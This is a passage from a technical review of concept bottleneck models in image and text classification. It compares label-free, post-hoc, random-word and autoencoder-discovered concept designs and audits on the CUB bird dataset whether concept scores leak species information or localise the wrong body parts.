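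The skin lesion results also look strong, with a concept F1 of 0.66 to 0.67 from 340 images, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary bottleneck using all 7,000. But the "concepts" in that test are seven types of lesion, which largely determine the label, malignant or benign. The test therefore does not show how few images a model needs to learn clinical signs such as an irregular border.

Debole and colleagues also used the Gaussian process to choose which concepts people should label next, starting with the most uncertain. This active selection gave better concept predictions than random selection with the same labelling budget. It depends on trustworthy uncertainty estimates. The method's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was only 0.02 to 0.04 across the four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for fully labelled bottlenecks.

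Corrections that people make while using a model could supply more labels. Penaloza and colleagues simulated this by training on a quarter of CUB and then updating the encoder on the rest with concept labels alone. With their basic preference loss, using all the new concept labels gave worse results than using half, probably because the encoder's outputs drifted from those the label predictor was trained on. Keeping the encoder close to its previous version solved the problem.

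Labelling fewer images reduced purity more clearly than accuracy. On CelebA, 340 labelled images were enough to match the fully labelled bottleneck's label score, but separation was only 0.40 to 0.43, compared with 0.75 with full labelling. The pattern was the same on Shapes3D, where the concepts are simple properties such as shape and colour. With 340 labelled images, label scores were 0.98 to 0.99 and separation was about 0.80, while both were 0.99 with full labelling.

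## Bottlenecks whose concepts are labelled by other models

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and, for its training images, a value for each concept on the list. Pretrained models can supply both, so researchers can build a bottleneck for a dataset that has only class labels. Most designs follow this outline:

1. A language model such as GPT-3 proposes concept names for each class. For a barn swallow, it might suggest "forked tail".
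2. A vision-language model scores the training images against each name. The usual choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text and maps both into the same space. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the name's vector.
3. A concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the hidden values of an image classifier. Some designs skip this step and use the scores directly.
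4. A linear layer predicts the label from the concept scores. A penalty keeps most of its weights at zero, so each class depends on a limited number of concepts.

Nobody checks the scores along the way, so a unit named "forked tail" may measure something else.

### Post-hoc bottlenecks

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced an early version that leaves a trained network unchanged. Each concept has a vector c in the network's last hidden layer, and an image with hidden values h gets the score h·c/‖c‖². The vector can come from a linear classifier trained on 50 pairs of example images, as in TCAV. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder can instead produce the vector from the concept's name. The names came from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers", because language models were not yet used to propose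 them.

A hybrid version adds a side channel, a second linear layer that takes h directly as input. This layer is trained after the concept part is frozen, to correct the remaining errors. The table gives accuracy, except for COCO-Stuff (mean average precision) and the two skin-lesion datasets (AUC).

| Task | Original network | Concepts from images | With side channel | Concepts from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
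| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.755 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | – |
| ISIC (skin) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | – |

The bottleneck's performance was comparable to the original network's on CUB and on HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset for which it used only eight concepts. But accuracy fell by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and AUC fell by 0.085 on ISIC, even though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe performance as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

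The side channel recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is unsurprising because the "original network" on CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC was a linear layer on h, so the side channel could have reached the same accuracy without any concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the side channel changes predictions only when the concept-based prediction is wrong, though they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

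The method needs few labels. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations to perform similarly. Text descriptions can replace the labels entirely, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a melanoma.

### Label-free bottlenecks

Text vectors work only when the backbone, the network that supplies the hidden values, is CLIP. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) and automated the choice of concepts. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. They then deleted names longer than 30 characters, names too similar to a class or to each other, and names that CLIP did not match well to any training image.

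For each remaining concept, one unit learns to imitate CLIP's scores. Let q be the list of the unit's outputs over the training images and p the list of CLIP's scores, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean counts as 27 and an image one standard deviation above it counts as 1, so the images that show the concept most clearly dominate the comparison. Units with a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images are dropped. The final layer keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor, even for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

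The table compares the result with the ordinary network and with a version of that network whose final layer is equally sparse.

| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | Sparse final layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
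| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck was 2.4 to 5.0 points of accuracy below the ordinary network. It was more accurate than the sparse network on three tasks and less accurate on two. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from this that the concepts themselves do not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, however, the concept layer has more than twice as many units as the 2,048 hidden values it takes as input, so it names its units but does not narrow the network.

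On CUB, the label-free and post-hoc models each scored 2.4 points below their own black box, so these results give no reason to think that the newer, label-free method loses less accuracy on birds. The label-free model scored 74.3% and the post-hoc model 58.8%. Both teams used a ResNet-18 from the same public collection as the black box, but Oikarinen and colleagues measured its accuracy as 76.7% and Yuksekgonul and colleagues as 61.2%.

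### Using an object detector

Language models sometimes generate concepts that no image can show, such as "loud music", and CLIP still scores every image for them. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. A concept counts as present in an image if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and concepts it never finds are removed. Training also uses images cropped to a single box, so that the concept layer learns to recognise each concept without its surroundings.

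The detector checks each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. This procedure, described earlier, lets random words match black-box accuracy on CUB.

### Bottlenecks made of random words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the meaning of the concepts matters. They replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with strings of one to five random English words, scored the CUB photographs against them with CLIP and trained a linear layer on the scores. With 512 concepts, the classifier was as accurate with random words as with GPT-3's attributes. With random words, accuracy fell only a little at 256 concepts but sharply at 64.

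Their explanation is the same as for the random concepts in the digit experiments. A large enough set of linear scores preserves the information in an image's hidden values. This version of CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, and the vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular, so about 512 phrases are enough. Phrases that resemble each other, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", lose more information than random ones when there are many of them, although they did better than random words when there were few concepts.

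Srivastava and colleagues proved a related result for a concept layer with random weights. Suppose that the backbone produces d hidden values and that a linear classifier on them has weights w. If a new linear classifier sees only k random combinations of those values, the smallest squared error it can achieve in copying the original is, on average, at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

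where λ_max is the largest variance of the hidden values in any direction. With 512 hidden values, 128 random concepts lower the bound by a quarter, and 512 random concepts allow an exact copy. High accuracy from hundreds of concepts is therefore no evidence that any of them means what it is called.

A small set of real attributes can still be useful. Yan and colleagues searched the attributes GPT-3 had generated to find those that best distinguish the classes. On CUB, accuracy was 60.3% with 32 attributes and 64.1% with 400, so the longer list added only 3.8 percentage points.

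### Limiting the concepts per decision

Srivastava and colleagues compare bottlenecks by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. A model with 200 classes and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. Comparing the lengths of the concept lists is misleading, because one model may use its whole list for every class while another uses only a few concepts per class from a much longer list.

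The next table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The black-box figures come from Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the same backbones.

| Task | Black box | Random concept layer | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB | 76.7% | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

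On three of the tasks, the limit separates meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. The random layer's accuracy also depends strongly on the limit. On CIFAR-100, the random layer averaged 47.2% over limits from 5 to 30, while VLG-CBM averaged 66.5%, barely above its accuracy at a limit of 5.

CUB is the exception, as a random layer with five concepts per class reached 68.9%, 15 points more than the label-free bottleneck. The backbone had already learned to recognise CUB's species, so even random combinations of its hidden values separate them well. With CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, the random layer reached only 25.4%, compared with 60.4% for VLG-CBM. A low NEC is therefore a weak safeguard when the backbone has already learned to distinguish the classes.

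The limit also heavily penalizes models whose final layer uses every concept for every class. Yan and colleagues' method can meet the limit only by describing all 200 species with the same five concepts, and its accuracy falls to 3.6%.

A list of a model's most important concepts also explains its predictions more fully if the model was restricted to a few concepts per class during training. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and 98% of those made by Yan and colleagues' method, so an explanation listing five concepts would leave out much of what determined those predictions. It changed only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

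### Machine labels against expert labels

These comparisons measure how well concepts predict classes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tests whether the concept labels are correct, using datasets that already have reliable labels. It gives every model the dataset's own concept names so that the machine labels can be compared with the originals.

The quality of the labels varied widely. On CUB, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO reported were correct (a precision of 0.97), and it found 90% of those present (a recall of 0.90). On CelebA's faces, the best labels came from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3D, CLIP had the highest precision, at only 0.32, although the concepts were simple colours and shapes. The researchers suspect that computer-generated scenes are too unlike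 the photographs these models learned from.

The figure for Grounding DINO on CUB may overstate how well it labels concepts. If the detector searched only for concepts assigned to the bird's species, as in VLG-CBM's usual procedure, and those concepts came from the class-level labels, it could rarely have reported a wrong one.

The study also introduces a leakage measure, LEAK. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each ℓ from 1 to the total number of concepts, it trains two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts. One uses the true values and the other uses the model's scores. If F_true(ℓ) and F_model(ℓ) are their F1 scores, then

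LEAK = Σ max(F_model(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0) / Σ (1 − F_true(ℓ))

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. Suppose there are two concepts, the true values give F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.80, and the model's scores give 0.75 and 0.80. LEAK is then 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36.

The table gives each model's LEAK and its F1 score for the label. LaBo is a bottleneck that passes CLIP's scores directly to the final layer.

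| Source of concepts | Shapes3D: label | Shapes3D: LEAK | CelebA: label | CelebA: LEAK | CUB: label | CUB: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA's answers | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

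On CelebA, where the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes, every machine-labelled model was at least as accurate as the model with human labels and leaked more. The model with human labels still had a LEAK of 0.41, so human labels did not prevent leakage.

As with the earlier accuracy-based measure Λ, CUB's true labels leave a model almost nothing to gain, so the near-zero values on CUB are not reassuring. The label-free bottleneck predicted species about as well as the model with human labels (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept score was 0.25 against 0.91, so its units mostly did not measure the attributes they were named after.

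The researchers call this concept score an AUC, but some of its averages are as low as 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It may be a different kind of area under a curve, so it is safer to use it only to compare models. The labelling models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expected larger ones to do better but need more computing power.

### Accuracy from the wrong concepts

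Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, examine the concepts that a model actually uses for each image. Their models switch off most concepts and predict the label from the rest. Precision is the share of active concepts that people marked as present in that image, and sparsity is the share of concepts switched off. Clarity combines these with label accuracy in a harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

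Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, so it is low if any one of them is low. For example, a model with a sparsity of 0.956, a precision of 0.183 and an accuracy of 0.764 has a Clarity of 0.38.

They compared several designs on CUB, using its 312 attributes as the concepts. The table shows each design at its highest Clarity.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
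| Standard bottleneck, human labels | 61.7% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 55.5% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 70.1% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Selected concepts, CLIP scores | 76.4% | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Selected concepts, human labels | 77.5% | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The two example birds in Panousis and Marcos have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. If that is typical, choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.09. The post-hoc bottleneck was barely better than that, and the CLIP-based designs were not much better. CUB's workers missed some attributes, which lowers every model's precision, but this cannot explain why models with human labels did so much better on the same images.

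This happens because CLIP hardly recognises these attributes. Its scores for them had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for a simple predictor trained on human labels. Yan and colleagues had earlier reported that CLIP's scores for the 312 attributes predicted the species with 52.6% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for human labels, and inferred that the human labels are noisier. Given CLIP's low AUCs, it is more likely that its scores describe the bird's general appearance, whatever attribute they are named after.

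Within each family of models, the most accurate versions were less precise. With CLIP scores, one way of selecting concepts raised accuracy from 76.4% to 83.2% but lowered precision from 0.18 to 0.15. With human labels, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0% but lowered precision from 0.54 to 0.34. Panousis and Marcos call this a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. The trade-off is not strict, since the selected concepts with human labels were 16 points more accurate than the standard bottleneck and 0.11 less precise. They also note that the post-hoc and label-free methods were designed for much larger vocabularies.

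In one study, 50 participants each saw the active concepts for 30 images and judged whether the model had classified each image correctly. A model's average trust score, meaning participants' confidence that the model was right, correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity, 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The reported significance levels imply that these correlations used only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. The correlations also don't show whether participants' confidence was justified.

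### Testing concept sets and learning from an opaque teacher

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses the random-word problem in two ways. Before training, Tapli and colleagues test whether a list of concepts suits a dataset. They take the 100 best-matching concepts for an image, convert their scores to probabilities and calculate the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and rises to ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 match equally well.

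On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the real bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The small difference on CUB fits the evidence that vision-language models have trouble with fine details of birds. It also means that a sensible list can fail the test because the scoring model is poor.

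Their other remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, so that the encoder and the final layer can no longer combine into a single linear classifier. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by about 25 points, whereas before it had made almost no difference. But the model scored about 85% with relevant concepts, so it still scored roughly 60% with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

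The non-linear step also lowers accuracy, and Tapli and colleagues use an opaque teacher to recover some of the lost accuracy. The teacher is a linear classifier trained directly on the image features. The bottleneck's final layer learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs, which rate how plausible each of the other classes is.

| Task | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with teacher | Teacher |
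|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The teacher closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet and an eighth on Places365. Since the extra loss applies to the final layer, it changes how the model uses the concept scores, not what they contain. If the scores leak, the teacher can help the final layer use the leaked information. Tapli and colleagues say that these models still need testing for leakage.

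The choice of labelling model mattered at least as much. With the same ResNet features, accuracy on the 100 classes ranged from 85.6% to 90.1% depending on which vision-language model scored the concepts. A stronger image encoder raised accuracy to 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for a linear classifier on that encoder's features. Much of the apparent progress between successive generations of bottleneck models may therefore come from better encoders.

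### Finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards

A list of concepts written in advance may omit some that the classifier needs or include some that it cannot detect. Several designs therefore take concepts from a trained network, often with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of mostly inactive features. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image features, names each resulting feature after the closest entry in a large vocabulary, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting features. This needs no concept labels, but it works only with CLIP, and users cannot choose the vocabulary. UCBM (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) also discovers its concepts without labels, and adds a gate that selects a few of them for each image.

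*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by De Santis, Tong and colleagues, extends the idea to any image classifier. Their method, M-CBM, treats each name as a hypothesis and trains a new concept layer to match it:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the black box. The team removes rarely active features as long as this barely affects the black box's predictions.
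2. GPT-4.1 sees ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. It proposes a name, which must not be the name of a class.
3. The same model labels up to 1,000 images for each concept, in grids of 25. Half of them activate the feature and half do not, and both halves are spread across the classes so that the labels do not simply reveal the class.
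4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

Labelling takes about 40 calls to GPT-4.1 per concept, so De Santis and colleagues label only part of the dataset. They found that M-CBM was more accurate than earlier bottlenecks when all used equally few concepts. The professional body Engineers Ireland reports that their models use five concepts per prediction, and quotes De Santis as saying that black-box models "still outperform ours".

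Other recent designs drop different parts of this process. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also uses a multimodal model to name and score the extracted concepts, but it rebuilds each image's features from a few of those concepts and classifies the rebuilt features. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) convert a frozen classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or image-concept labels, and derive the final layer without supervised training. They applied the method to more than 40 classifiers and report higher accuracy than supervised bottlenecks based on CLIP.

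Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, focus on choosing a small set of features. They train a black-box teacher and then add concepts to the bottleneck one at a time. Let R be the table of differences between the teacher's outputs and the best linear prediction of them from the concepts chosen so far, and let c_j list feature j's values over all the images. Each candidate gets the score

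s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

which is high if the feature is active where the bottleneck still disagrees with the teacher. The search considers only features found in parts of the image that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck does not. Training then hides a random number of the later concepts at each step, so the finished model can stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two concepts to recognise one picture of a gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95% confidence.

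On six image datasets, AnyBottle matched or beat the teacher on most and came within two points of it on the others. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active features. Each part of the selection process helped. The full process averaged 145 concepts and a loss of 0.4 points against the teacher, compared with 231 concepts and a loss of 2.1 points for random selection. Stammer and colleagues also found that the images that most activate a concept resembled each other more than in earlier designs. This similarity makes a concept easier to name but does not show that the name is correct.

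The same approach works for text. Earlier text bottlenecks used concepts that a language model suggested from misclassified examples, or selected them from a network's internal features. AnyBottle uses features from the language model Gemma. In its latest results, it sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 concepts, 0.2 points below its black-box teacher, and identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts with 76.0% accuracy using 100 concepts, matching its teacher. A linear classifier on the full set of features used more than 25,000 features for each task. To test the concepts' descriptions, one language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and another used the description to predict its activity in new documents. The predictions had correlations of 0.47 and 0.53 with the true activity, so the descriptions accounted for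 only about a quarter of the variation. With a weaker teacher, whose answers came directly from a language model's next-word probabilities, accuracy dropped to 70.5% on the news articles and 43.8% on the abstracts.

### How impurity passes from the source network

A discovered concept has no true labels, so the leakage scores described earlier cannot be applied to it directly, but there are good reasons to expect it to be impure. Suppose a feature adds 1 for stripes and 0.5 for red. It ranks images in the same order as the error-free "striped" score in the opening section, which also revealed the colour. If a naming model calls this feature "stripes", a bottleneck that uses its value directly also passes on information about colour under that name.

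Training a new concept layer, as M-CBM does, could remove the colour, but only if some labelled images show red without stripes or stripes without red. This example might have no such images, because the active ones come from the feature's highest values and are all red and striped, while the inactive ones are neither. A concept layer could then fit the labels equally well by detecting red or stripes, even if every label is correct. With real features, some labelled images will show only one of the two properties, but the feature still influences which images the labelling model is given.

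A bottleneck can also inherit the wrong reasons for a prediction. AnyBottle adds whatever concepts best reproduce its teacher's outputs. If the teacher recognises a disease partly from a ruler in the photograph, a "ruler" concept will reduce the bottleneck's disagreement with the teacher and may be added. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a person can review a few dozen concepts and find such shortcuts. That works if the shortcut has its own accurately named concept, but it is much harder if the ruler is mixed into a feature called "irregular border".

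Stammer and colleagues also argue that representing each concept as a single number instead of a vector limits leakage. The limit may be loose, since a single unit in Margeloiu and colleagues' X-ray experiment carried almost all the information needed to predict arthritis severity.

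## Audits of where bird-recognition accuracy comes from

CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs) often classify more than 70% of the birds in CUB correctly, while Saralajew and colleagues reached 37.5% using the true attributes of each photograph. To explain the difference, they tested whether predictions bypass the concept scores and whether the scores reflect the species instead of the attributes they are named after. Several other studies have tested for the second problem by covering or replacing parts of the bird.

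### What the 37.5% measures

Saralajew and colleagues tried logistic regression, a small neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, but the others were nearly as accurate, so the choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the low figure. Keeping only the answers that workers had rated as definite lowered accuracy, because it also discarded information. Class-level labels would have been useless here because they identify the species.

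A higher figure is possible, because the labels are noisy and don't record matters of degree. The training set may also lower the figure, since its 4,796 photographs are only about 24 per species.

Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a "reference band". A classifier should reach an accuracy near this figure if the scores it uses contain only the information in the labels.

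### Rebuilding predictions from the concept scores

If a model's prediction depends only on its concept scores, a new classifier given the same scores should predict the species about as well. Saralajew and colleagues froze trained models and fitted linear probes to their soft scores, their rounded scores and, for CEMs, their internal vectors. The "bypass gap" is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the probe on soft scores.

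| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |

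Probes on the CEM's vectors recovered nearly all of its accuracy, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors. A person who reads all 112 scores still doesn't see everything the prediction depends on.

The CBM's gaps help show how accurate the method is. A CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so its gap of 3.6 points can't reflect a real bypass. Part of the gap may arise because the label predictor was trained together with the encoder, whereas the probe was trained afterwards. The CEM's gap of 7.2 points with class-level labels is only twice as large, so it is fairly weak evidence of a bypass. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points with instance-level labels, against 1.0 for the CBM, is much more convincing.

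Saralajew and colleagues also compared the CEM's rounded scores with the attribute lists of all 200 species. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only about four of the 112 attributes. The closest list belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs and to the species the CEM predicted for 79.5%, so for about a fifth of the photographs the CEM predicted a different species from the one its visible scores described best.

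### Limiting what each feature can see

Scores that identify the species may do so through visible attributes or through other cues. To separate these possibilities, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose design they could vary:

1. A network computes a list of features at each position on a grid over the image.
2. Separate layers for each concept turn those features into a vector for that concept.
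3. The concept's score at each position is the cosine similarity between this vector and a learned vector.
4. The highest score over all positions becomes the concept's score for the image.

Researchers usually trained the concept model on concept labels alone, then froze it and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from its concept scores. These scores are the probe's only input, so its accuracy measures how well they identify the species.

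The most important design choice was the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a single feature. In ResNet-50 it covers most or all of the image. BagNets limit it to a small square, such as 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The table gives results with class-level labels.

| Network | Trained on | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
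|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 0.83 | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 0.74 | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 0.72 | 55.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores comes from outside a local patch. The fall from 72% to 43% supports this, but some of it may come from errors in predicting attributes. Concept accuracy of 95.8% means about five wrong attributes per photograph, while 90.4% means about eleven, which makes similar species harder to tell apart. With 9-pixel patches, concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% that a model would get by always answering "absent". These patches are too small to show a beak's shape or a wing's pattern, so the lowest figures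 partly reflect the model's inability to detect concepts, in addition to its loss of shortcuts.

The effect of adding species labels to training is easier to interpret because the network stays the same. The accuracy of species predictions from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but the scores became less accurate measures of the attributes, with concept accuracy falling from 90% to 71% and concept AUC from 0.83 to 0.72.

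Sharing one set of layers among all the concepts lowered species accuracy from 43% to 21% with 33-pixel patches, and from 72% to 65% with ResNet-50. The drop is largely due to scoring by cosine similarity, because a single vector can't point towards both "yellow wing" and "striped wing" unless the two learned vectors are almost the same.

The last design choice concerns vector length. An ordinary CBM computes a concept score as

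s = w·g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where g is the image's feature vector, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. A long feature vector can therefore push many scores to extremes at once. In a separate test on a standard CBM, the product of the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, which Saralajew and colleagues take as evidence that length carries species information. But it also confined every score to between −1 and 1, which may simply have made the model harder to train.

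The most restricted model used 33-pixel patches, separate layers, cosine scoring and no species labels. Its scores gave 43% accuracy after training on class-level labels and 25% after training on instance-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues place both figures within the band around 37%, but a result could easily fall within a band that wide. They also did not test every combination of the four choices, and replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet may change more than the visible region. They therefore read the ablation as evidence of how species information gets into the scores. It doesn't show how many points of a model's accuracy come from each source.

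### When the head stands in for the wing

Each BagNet score comes from one known patch, so researchers can check whether the "yellow wing" score comes from the wing. Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance from each concept's highest-scoring patch to the body part that CUB's annotators had marked. A patch counts as a hit if its centre is within about 34 pixels of the part. A random point in the image would be that close about 7% of the time, or less often for a part near the edge.

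| Body part | Hits with class-level labels | Hits with instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is very useful for telling species apart, and these labels assign the same wing colour to every image of a species, even when the wing is hidden. The restricted model's 43% accuracy therefore still depends partly on recognising the species.

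Instance-level labels weakened this shortcut without removing it. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, and checked whether each peak was closer to the correct part than to the other one. The peak was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Both tests cover only concepts that were present and that the model had detected, so they don't show what causes false alarms.

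In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) had already found similar problems in ordinary bottlenecks. They used a saliency method to find the point that most affected each concept score, then checked whether a 90-by-90-pixel box around it contained the right body part. For standard CBMs built on eight different networks, the box contained the right part 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. The CBM with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest rate. When they removed the bird's head from one photograph, the probability of "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

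A box of that size covers about 16% of the usual 224 by 224 pixel image, so the lowest results are no better than chance. The saliency method may have caused some of the misses, but the forehead example doesn't depend on that method.

Huang and colleagues also built a model that compares 2,000 learned prototypes, each meant to represent a part of the bird, with every position in the image. It predicts concepts from the best matches, and extra training losses encourage concepts about the same body part to use the same region. Hits rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, while species accuracy stayed close to a black-box model's. This suggests that localisation can improve without lowering accuracy. But a position in a deep network can receive information from much of the image, so a match located at the wing may also reflect the head. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*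 (2026) lets users inspect the prototype behind each concept prediction. On CUB, however, it treats the whole photograph as one part, as Saralajew and colleagues point out.

Post-hoc bottlenecks, which take concept vectors from a finished network, have a more basic problem in that the concepts they rely on most are often absent from the bird. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ranked concepts by their contribution to each prediction, calculated as the concept's score times its weight. When the model named the species correctly, the top concept was present in the bird only 55% of the time. This figure may be slightly harsh, because a negative score with a negative weight also counts as a contribution, and in that case the model is using the concept's absence as evidence. The centre of the relevant bird part fell within the most active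 twelfth of the image 13.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a random twelfth.

### Covering the part that a concept describes

Covering a body part can be used to test any model, including one without local features. For each concept present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated parts.

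The CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average when the relevant part was blurred, and by about 0.031 when an unrelated part was blurred. Probabilities close to 1 can hide a change in the underlying evidence, but if the model used the relevant part, blurring it should still have lowered the scores more than blurring another part. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction often changed while the scores hardly did.

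The restricted BagNet model's concept scores fell much more, by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the fall came from the head. Blurring it lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by 0.135. The two models used different networks, image preparation and scales, so only comparisons within each model are meaningful.

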